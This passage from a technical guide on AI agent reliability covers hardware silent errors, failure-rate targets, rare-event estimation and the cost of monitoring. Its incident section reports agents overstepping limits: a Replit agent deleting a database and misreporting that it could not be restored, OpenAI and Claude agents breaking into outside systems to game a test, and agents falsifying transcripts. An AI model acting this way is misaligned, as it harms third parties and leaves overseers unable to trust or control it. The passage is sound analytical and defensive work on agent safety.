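An agent can also act outside its permitted scope. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A test of task success may miss such an action or even reward it, because the task may have required the purchase. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. For example, giving an agent login credentials that don't permit deletion protects data better than a written rule against deleting it.

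The hardware can make silent errors too, because its built-in error correction generally does not cover the arithmetic inside a processor. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Facebook, 2021) describes a processor that computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The software used such results as file sizes, so files wrongly given a size of 0 went missing from its output without an error message. Tests across hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of faulty processors.

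Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines in *Cores that don't count* (2021). One core made an error when encrypting data and exactly reversed it when decrypting, so a check that did both on that core would have passed, but decrypting on any other machine would have produced gibberish. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training to silent data corruption, a count that excludes any corruption nobody detected.

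The risk from faulty arithmetic is tiny for one database migration, but it belongs on the list of costly errors for a company that runs millions of migrations or trains a model for months on thousands of processors. Comparing totals computed on two different machines would catch many of these errors.

### Recorded incidents and their delays

Four cases provide data on how severe errors are and how long they go undetected. Three come from AI companies' own tests, in which the models ran without the full safeguards of released products, so the cases do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

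| Case | Action began | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit customer's database | July 2025 | After the customer complained publicly | During the same project |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July, 9 days later | Within 5 days, from its own monitoring |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August, 54 days later | 11 September, 84 days later |
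| Anthropic's test runs | April 2026 for the earliest | 24 July, about three months later | From 27 July, when Anthropic told them |

The investor Jason Lemkin had told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, but it deleted a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives and told him he could not restore it. He tried anyway and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent plans without acting. In the end Lemkin lost mainly working time, but he could have lost the whole database if he had believed the agent.

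The Hugging Face case did more lasting damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently related to the test.

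Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed passwords and keys. OpenAI stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. By 25 July it had halted all use of the model mainly responsible. Replacing a stolen password can make it useless, but none of these measures can undo the copying of private code and data. The agents had also put some private test data into a public dataset.

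The nine days in the table understate OpenAI's delay, because earlier signs had appeared. In late May, an internal team saw agents using forbidden internet access and leaving messages for one another. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. After an outage, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. An FMEA should therefore estimate the chance that somebody stops the run, which can be much lower than the chance that a warning appears.

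In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). The agent read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records or deleted anything.

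OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past runs. It then took 29 days to notify the government, saying it needed to validate and investigate the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to a public mailbox, where staff found it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. Staff then began securing the portal, though this could not make the files private again, and the government set up a taskforce. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will also examine why the government's own systems missed the breach.

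Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The most serious incident exposed passwords and a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a harmful software package. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the public registry's security systems removed it, and removing it could not undo what it had already done on those systems.

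Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs, and offered to help the affected organisations repair the damage. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

### Unauthorised actions in pursuit of a goal

Several of these incidents were deliberate. The agents at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal took unauthorised actions because these seemed likely to help them finish a task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

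Anthropic had falsely told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it attributes the incidents more to this faulty setup than to the models' aims. That explanation is weaker for the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a system was real and continued. A newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The Replit agent broke an explicit instruction, but the reason is unclear from the public record.

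A slip is no more likely where protection is weak, but an agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task will tend to find the weak place. When an agent searches this way, multiplying the failure rates of several barriers can greatly understate the risk. Separate runs may not be independent either, since the agents at OpenAI shared what they discovered.

A list could have included impossible tasks as a warning sign. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An analyst can therefore ask, for each task, what the agent might do if it cannot succeed by permitted means. In the migration, an agent without permission to read one table might look for another employee's password.

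The analysis should also cover the records used to detect errors. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Logs that the agents could not alter would have been stronger evidence. METR's figures have limits, because its three investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and a small fraction of the activity was missing from their data.

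These cases are probably not a complete record. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki site, which the company confirmed only after Reuters published the story. ITPro mentions six other cases of unintended behaviour that OpenAI disclosed that month. A developer can use such reports to add entries to the list and to estimate delays.

### Failure targets in aviation and industrial safety

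Other industries set numerical limits on failures according to their severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, sets them for the systems of large aircraft. A catastrophic failure condition, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board, should have an average probability of about 10^-9 or less per flight hour. The limit is 10^-7 for hazardous conditions and 10^-5 for major ones. US regulations also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

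The aviation limit of one per billion flight hours applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, although Rabanser and colleagues summarise it as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Under the circular's assumption of about a hundred potentially catastrophic conditions in an aircraft, the total is about one catastrophic failure per ten million flight hours.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a device that closes a valve when pressure rises too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The 2010 edition sets separate limits for functions that are needed at most once a year and for those needed more often or continuously.

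| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the function must act (at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more often or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 10^-5, without a unit. In the standard, 10^-5 is the lower edge of the SIL 4 band for functions that rarely act, so the requirement is a probability of failure below 10^-4 each time such a function is needed.

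Suppose a monitor blocks 95% of an agent's attempts to delete a live database. If the agent attempts this less than once a year, the monitor's 5% failure rate falls within the band for SIL 1. To reach SIL 4, the monitor would have to miss fewer than one attempt in 10,000. A company whose agents attempt deletions every week would have to use the hourly limits instead.

No one has shown that an AI agent meets the strictest of these targets. Supporting a rate of 10^-9 per hour with 95% confidence through testing alone would require about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand agents running continuously more than 340 years. Instead of relying on such tests, aircraft makers combine the known failure rates of components in fault trees. They control design errors through strict development methods that trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can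 trace requirements to a neural network's learned rules in this way.

Frequent changes to the system are another obstacle. Pan and colleagues argue that test evidence may no longer hold after a change to the model, its instructions or its tools. The software part of IEC 61508 also does not recommend AI-based fault correction at SIL 2 or above.

A developer can still adopt aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, without knowing any failure rate. In the migration, this would mean protecting the backups with a password that the agent does not have and cannot obtain.

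## Estimating how often a rare error will happen

The failure rates in the database-migration example were guesses. The most direct way to replace them with measurements is to run the agent many times under realistic conditions and count the failures. This works for common errors, but an error that occurs once in 100,000 runs will almost never appear in a test of a few thousand.

### What a test without failures shows

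Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a costly error. If its failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. A tester can ask how high p could be before a clean result would be less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The value 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

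Six hundred clean trial migrations would therefore support the guess that the agent deletes the live database in no more than 1 migration in 200. A thousand clean trials of the refund agent would only rule out failure rates above 3 in 1,000, which still allows 3,000 failures a day at a million runs a day. Supporting an upper limit of one in a million takes three million clean trials. Greater confidence requires more trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 99% intervals, so a million trials without a failure gave an upper limit of 5.3 in a million instead of 3.

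The rule applies only to independent trials. Suppose a tester runs the agent on 100 invoices, 100 times each, for 10,000 results. If whether the agent fails depends only on the invoice, the repeated runs add no information, so the sample size is 100 and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

A fault tree can reduce the number of trials needed. In the migration example, the company loses its records if the agent deletes the live database and no usable backup exists, a risk estimated from the fault tree at 1 migration in 2,000. Testing this directly would take 6,000 clean migrations. Testing the two failures separately would take 600 clean migrations, which bound the rate of deletion at 1 in 200, and 30 successful attempts to restore a backup, which bound the rate of backup failure at 1 in 10. The product of these bounds is also 1 in 2,000. The joint confidence is somewhat lower than in the direct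 test, at least 90%, and the product is not a valid bound if a single mistake can destroy both the database and the backup.

Measuring a rate takes many more trials than bounding it. With n trials and a failure rate of p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For rare failures, this is roughly the rate divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate requires about 100 failures. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes about 10 million trials, which would cost a million dollars at 10 cents per trial. The 95% range would still extend about 20% on either side of the estimate.

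### Testing more where failures are likely

Testers can run fewer tests if they know where failures tend to occur. Suppose the refund agent fails on one request in 10,000, and refunds in foreign currencies make up 1% of requests but 80% of failures. In a random sample, about 99% of the tests would go to requests that rarely fail. Importance sampling takes more tests from the risky group and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

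Let P be the probability of an input in real use and Q its probability in the test. Each failure counts as P/Q of a failure, and the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × the sum of P/Q over all the failures found in N tests

In the refund example, the best split gives one test in six to foreign-currency refunds. With 600,000 tests, the calculation is as follows:

| Group | Share of real requests | Tests | Expected failures | Weight of each failure | Weighted failures |
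|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-currency refunds | 1% | 100,000 | 800 | 0.06 | 48 |
| Other refunds | 99% | 500,000 | 10 | 1.19 | 12 |

The weighted failures total 60 in 600,000 tests, which gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. The standard error is 7% of the rate, compared with 13% for 600,000 random tests. It would take about 3.5 times as many random tests to match that precision.

The saving is modest because about five-sixths of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ten or so failures among other refunds. If foreign-currency refunds accounted for 98% of failures, the best split would give them 41% of the tests and reduce the number needed about 17-fold. If each group has a share P of real inputs, s of failures and Q of tests, the ratio of the number of tests needed to the number needed with random testing is the sum of sP/Q over all groups.

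A tester who tried only foreign-currency refunds would measure 0.8 failures per 10,000 requests precisely but miss the other 0.2. Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate only if the test has some chance of selecting every input on which the agent might fail.

### The cross-entropy method

A tester often doesn't know in advance which inputs are risky. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s, learns this from the failures themselves. Kim and colleagues applied it to inputs described by several features, such as the names and numbers in an arithmetic problem. Their procedure has five steps:

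1. Draw a batch of inputs, with every value of each feature equally likely at first.
2. Run the model on them and keep the failures.
3. Weight each failure by P/Q, and work out what share of the weighted failures has each value of each feature.
4. Move the sampling probabilities part of the way towards those shares, then draw the next batch. If a batch contains no failures, leave the probabilities unchanged.
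5. After the last batch, mix in some inputs drawn at their original frequencies, and use the weighted formula to estimate the failure rate.

Suppose one feature of the input is a fraction with ten equally likely values, and 80% of failures involve 2/7. In each round, Kim and colleagues moved the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards the shares observed among failures. On average, the first round would raise the probability of drawing 2/7 from 10% to 17%, and ten rounds would raise it to about 56%. If one draw in ten then comes from the original frequencies, the probability falls to 51%. These draws ensure that every input keeps at least a tenth of its original probability, so no failure can have a weight above ten in the estimate.

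Moving only part of the way also keeps the estimate precise. With 2/7 in 51% of the tests, this example needs about half as many tests as random sampling for the same precision. If the tester continued until 2/7 appeared in 80% of the tests, matching its share of failures, that saving would disappear. Failures with other fractions would be rare in the tests and each would carry a large weight, so their random variation would make the estimate less precise.

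### Evidence from arithmetic problems

Kim and colleagues tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school arithmetic problems by changing names and numbers. The model answered each version several times, and a failure meant that the majority answer was wrong.

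The failures were highly concentrated. In one template for each model, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. For gpt-oss-20b, that value was the fraction 2/7, and in one example the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini made errors on 35 × 43. When a recipe called for one cup of water, the Qwen model tended to convert the cup unnecessarily into 16 teaspoons.

For an equally narrow confidence interval, random sampling usually needed between 1 and 17 times as many inferences as the method. The largest ratio was 156, for Gemini on a template where it took the majority of 16 answers. When Gemini took the majority of four answers on the same template, the method needed almost as many inferences as random sampling, because random slips had spread the failures over more inputs. The same was true on another template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and the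 failures were less concentrated.

On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of problems and the Qwen model on 0.0614%. Both would score above 99.9% on a benchmark, and each would more likely than not make no errors in a test of 1,000 such problems. Over a million problems, though, the Qwen model would make about 360 more errors than gpt-oss-20b.

These rates are still 25 to 61 times higher than the one failure in 100,000 that "five nines" of reliability allows. The researchers reused stored answers to approximate fresh ones, and excluded any model-template pair that had too few failures to measure. The method also depended on a description of the inputs that happened to isolate the cause. A tester who described refunds only by amount would not discover that foreign currencies cause the failures.

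### Sampling from an altered model

A model can also fail on an ordinary input because of an unlucky random choice. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by giving five openly available models 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to obtain banking details. They compared each model's most likely reply to each request with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

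| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For some requests, the chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B may have been only one in several thousand, so the right-hand column doesn't mean that most of its replies were harmful. But a person who can repeat a request, or an agent that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, may eventually encounter the rare response.

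To avoid taking 10,000 samples per request, Angell and colleagues made a copy of each model more likely to write harmful replies. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and added some of that difference to the copy's activity as it wrote. They then sampled from the copy and weighted each harmful reply by P/Q, where P is now the probability that the original model would write the reply and Q is the probability that the copy would. If the copy writes a particular harmful reply 20% of the time and the original writes it 0.002% of the time, that reply counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

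This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have had a 5% chance of including any failures.

The estimates also changed greatly with wording. When the researchers reworded a request for ways to demean someone because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The comparison by ordinary sampling used only 10,000 replies, too few to verify the smaller estimate. But the larger estimate is enough to show that the rate for a single wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond to users who phrase the request differently.

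The method requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. It also depends on the program that judges whether a reply is harmful. If the program wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 and the true failure rate is one in 10,000, about ten of every eleven apparent failures will be false. People therefore need to check the flagged cases, especially those that contribute most to the estimate.

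### Longer outputs and rarer failures

Agents write far more text than a single reply contains, which makes the weights less stable because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If these ratios vary independently by about 5%, a typical variation changes the weight by a factor of about 5 over 1,000 tokens and about 150 over 10,000 tokens. A few outputs can then determine most of the estimate.

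Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried to control this by training the altered copy to produce the failure while penalising it for departing too far from the original. The training doesn't need examples of the failure, but it does need a signal of whether the copy is getting closer to producing it. They tested the method on more than 300 artificial events, some as rare as one in a billion, where they could check the results against independent estimates of the true probabilities. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

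The estimates for these events were still rough. In tests with GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates fell within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, a factor of about 16. If the estimate were one in 100 million, the true probability could be anywhere from about one in 6 million to one in 1.6 billion. The largest model in the study had only about 2.6 billion weights because repeatedly checking hundreds of estimates takes a lot of computation.

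An altered copy can also learn to fail in one way and rarely fail in others. An agent could, for example, lose data by deleting a database or by overwriting it. If the copy almost never overwrites anything, the estimate will probably cover only deletion. It may still look precise, because overwrites would be too rare to appear in a small sample.

Testers can avoid altering the model by concentrating their sampling on unfinished outputs that seem likely to end in the rare event. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) take every sample from the original model, use its internal activity to identify these outputs, and periodically move more of the sampling budget to them.

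*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure through a series of less severe ones. The method sends the model a batch of prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, creates variations of them and repeats. If 10% of the prompts in each batch pass each of three successive thresholds, and 20% of the final batch reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. The method needs no access to the model's weights, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations.

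The failure in those two tests was an excessively long reply. Length is easy to measure, and the method can use it to measure how close each prompt came to causing the failure. But a database is either deleted or not, so a tester would have to find a useful intermediate measure, such as whether the agent has connected to the live database or drafted a deletion command.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test cases

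Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In 2025, Jones and colleagues applied it to language models to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model will misbehave and convert it to a score:

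ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share often falls roughly in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a. In the following invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the rest are forecasts.

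| Queries | Score that one of them is likely to reach | Probability of failure on that query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

According to the forecast, a deployment with a million queries is likely to include one on which the model fails more than a third of the time, even if the test produced no failures.

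Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The longest forecasts extended over three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment would cover six.

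Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of complete replies would have taken too much computation. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of a harmful reply in any wording. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But this was an easy test, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and contained other versions of the same requests.

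Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious weakness. They applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights.

A forecast can be too low because the risk of the worst queries rises faster than the fitted line, or because the test set lacks a rare kind of query. In one experiment, 0.32% of the prompts were specially designed attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Fitting a different curve wouldn't solve this problem, because the ordinary prompts revealed little about how the model would respond to the attacks.

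Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model to make its worst failures more predictable from ordinary test cases. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made leaks much less likely. But training on the forecast alone could make the model more dangerous. Without a safeguard, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

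### When real use differs from the test

All these methods estimate a failure rate for a particular set of inputs. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from random points in another model's representation of language. They describe the resulting probabilities as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see a failure.

The failure rate can depend as much on the mix of users as on the model. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the chance of a safety violation per turn of conversation, given a chosen share of malicious users. For example, if malicious users cause a violation once in 1,000 turns and everyone else once in 10 million, the overall rate is about 10 per million turns when 1% of users are malicious and about 1 per million when 0.1% are. An error in the estimated share therefore causes a similar error in the estimated failure rate.

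OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the last reply from past conversations, had a new model write another, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. They used these counts to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release, and later compared the forecasts with its actual behaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

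The largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the measure that the model's training had rewarded. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The main cause was that the replay did not fully reproduce the conditions and tools of the real service, while changes in what users asked mattered less. Without the differences between the replay and the real service, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

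Most of the study excluded agents, but the finding is relevant to them because they depend heavily on tools. For example, an agent migrating a database might delete the wrong copy after a timeout, but a trial on a small, tidy database may never time out. Replay also needs a very large sample to reveal very rare failures, and the researchers expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 3 in 100,000. Assuming that the new model would behave like the previous one gave forecasts about as good overall as replay's, although replay was usually better for behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

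These studies mostly measured single replies. To turn an error rate per step into a rate per run, testers have to make assumptions about how much errors cluster in the same runs and whether they become more frequent as a run goes on. Where possible, testers should check the result against complete runs.

### What to report

A decision-maker needs to know how uncertain an estimate such as "one failure per million runs" is. For a rate measured by counting, the report should give a confidence interval. For an estimate from a forecast or an altered model, it should also show how much the result changes when the tester repeats the calculation with different samples, because the interval from one calculation may not account for an entire way of failing.

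*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* shows why an estimate of zero needs particular care. Its method searches for rare outputs by gradually changing text, which works when the outputs are moderately rare. When Yang and colleagues used it to look for events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none, although they knew the events could occur.

Estimators can also err in a consistent direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods of estimating the probability of events that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times in very small models. Some searches found no failures and gave an estimate of zero, while another method tended to overestimate. Which method ranked best depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates. For a loss that could bankrupt a company, a method that tends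 to overestimate may be the better choice, and a budget for checking can allow for that tendency.

A report on the migration agent might contain the following entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | No deletion of the live database in 600 trial migrations |
| Range | 0 to 0.5% per migration, with 95% confidence |
| Assumptions | The trial databases resemble those of real customers, the trials are independent, and the model, instructions and tools stay the same |
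| Failures not searched for | Deletions after a network failure, errors in databases with more than a million records, and actions by an agent that lacks a permission it needs |

A company that has recorded some failures in normal use can also estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. A method that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If a company has recorded 40 failures, and six kinds have each occurred once, the chance is roughly 15%. The estimate doesn't measure how much damage that failure will do, and it leaves out errors that nobody has noticed.

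## Deciding whether checking pays and how often to check

A monitor is worth using if the losses it prevents exceed the resources it uses, including the time people spend on false alarms. A developer with even a rough estimate of the failure rate can compare the two for a single run, then work out where and how often to check.

### The value of monitoring one run

Let p be the chance that a run contains a costly error, and d the detection rate, the share of such errors that the monitor catches in time to act. An error that nobody catches costs L, while one that the monitor catches costs only R, the price of recovery. The monitor raises false alarms in a share f of sound runs, and each takes A to handle. It also costs M per run whether or not anything goes wrong. On average, the value of monitoring a run is

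p × d × (L − R) − f × A − M

Suppose an agent can make an error that costs $200,000, or $500 if a monitor catches it. The monitor detects 70% of these errors and raises a false alarm in 2% of error-free runs. It costs $10 a run to operate, and each false alarm takes $100 of staff time, so monitoring costs $12 a run in total. It saves an average of 0.7 × $199,500, or $139,650, per error.

| Chance of a costly error | Loss prevented per run | Cost of monitoring | Net value per run |
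|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $139.65 | $12 | $127.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $13.97 | $12 | $1.97 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.40 | $12 | −$10.60 |

The monitor breaks even at about one costly error in 11,600 runs. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 35,000 trials without a costly error to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than that.

The decision depends mostly on p, because the other numbers in the formula are usually much less uncertain. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a detection rate of 50% would turn the $2 gain into a $2 loss, and a detection rate of 90% would raise the gain to $6. Misestimating p by a factor of ten, however, can change the result by more than $100.

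A developer who cannot narrow down p should use its average rather than its most likely value. If the three rates in the table seem equally plausible, the middle one gives a gain of $2, but their average, 1 in 2,700, gives about $40. Most of that gain comes from the one-in-three chance that errors are as common as 1 in 1,000. If the monitor is easy to remove, the developer can install it first and reconsider once real use narrows the range.

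Developers often measure the detection rate on common errors or on errors they have inserted, but costly errors may be harder to detect. The rate should count only alarms that lead somebody to stop the run, because when errors are rare, nearly all alarms are false, and this can make staff more likely to dismiss a real one.

### Losses that an organisation could not survive

The formula compares averages, which suits a company that can absorb an occasional $200,000 loss. Suppose that loss would bankrupt a small firm that makes 2,000 runs a year, with one costly error per 100,000 runs. Without the monitor, the firm has a 2% chance of bankruptcy each year and an 18% chance over ten years. The monitor lowers these chances to 0.6% and about 6%. By the formula, the monitor costs $21,200 a year more than it saves, but the owners might gladly pay that much, just as people pay more for fire insurance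 than they get back on average.

Part of the problem is that $200,000 is too low a value for L, because bankruptcy also destroys the firm's future profits. If the firm would otherwise be worth $3 million, the same monitor gains about $9 a run instead of losing $10.60.

Even with the right value of L, a decision based on averages can lead to a risk that the owners would refuse to take. They can instead set a maximum chance of ruin and find the cheapest way to stay below it. A limit of 0.1% a year would allow one undetected error in 2 million runs, so the monitor would have to catch at least 95% of errors. If it caught only 70%, the firm would need a second protection, however cheap the monitor was, such as withdrawing the permission that makes the error possible.

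L should also include harm to others. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, its operator may bear only part of the damage, and a calculation based on that part will underestimate how much protection is worthwhile.

### The best interval between checks

Checking during a long run also saves work. If step 50 of 1,000 goes wrong and nobody checks until the end, the agent wastes the 950 steps that follow.

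Suppose the system checks its work after every k steps, and each check takes as much computation as V steps. If the work passes, the system saves its state; otherwise it returns to the last saved state and repeats all k steps. Suppose also that the checks are always correct and that each step goes wrong independently with probability e.

A stretch of k steps is correct with probability (1 − e)^k, so it takes (1 − e)^(−k) attempts on average. Each attempt costs k + V. Dividing by the k steps of progress gives the cost per useful step, relative to a run with no errors and no checks:

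(1 + V/k)(1 − e)^(−k)

Longer intervals reduce the first factor, because the system pays for fewer checks, but increase the second, because each failure wastes more work. For small e, the product is roughly 1 + V/k + ek. The last two terms have the smallest sum when they are equal, which happens at

k = √(V/e)

Overhead is lowest, at about 2√(Ve), when checks are about √(V/e) steps apart. With V = 4 and e = 0.001, this approximation gives an interval of 63 steps, and the exact minimum is at 61.

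| Steps between checks | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 1.41 |
| 30 | 1.17 |
| 61 | 1.13 |
| 125 | 1.17 |
| 250 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 2.73 |

Checking every 61 steps adds 13% to the work. Checking a 1,000-step run only at the end, and starting again after a failure, multiplies the work by 2.7 on average. Checking every step is worse still, because the checks then take four times as much work as the steps.

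The overhead changes little when the interval between checks is near its optimum. If a developer's estimate of the error rate e is four times too low, the interval is twice as long as it should be, but the overhead rises only from 13% to 17%. A rough estimate is therefore good enough for choosing the interval, though it may be far too rough for deciding whether to monitor for a rare disaster.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove this result as a theorem and give the exact minimum:

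k = ½(√(V² + 4V/β) − V), where β = −ln(1 − e)

The best whole number of steps is always one of the two nearest to this value. The theorem assumes independent errors. Without that assumption, if the chance of an error at each step always lies between a lower and an upper limit, whatever happened in earlier steps, the expected cost lies between the formula's values at those two limits. A developer can use these bounds to allow for error rates that rise during a run.

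### The price and quality of the check

The square-root rule applies when a check takes the same effort however much work it covers. Running a test suite on a finished program may take the same effort after 10 edits as after 100. A reviewer who reads every step, however, takes ten times as long to check ten times as many steps. If the effort is purely proportional to the number of steps, waiting saves no checking effort and puts more work at risk, so the best policy is to check every step. If a check takes a fixed amount of effort plus some for each step, the square-root rule still holds with a slightly lower value of V.

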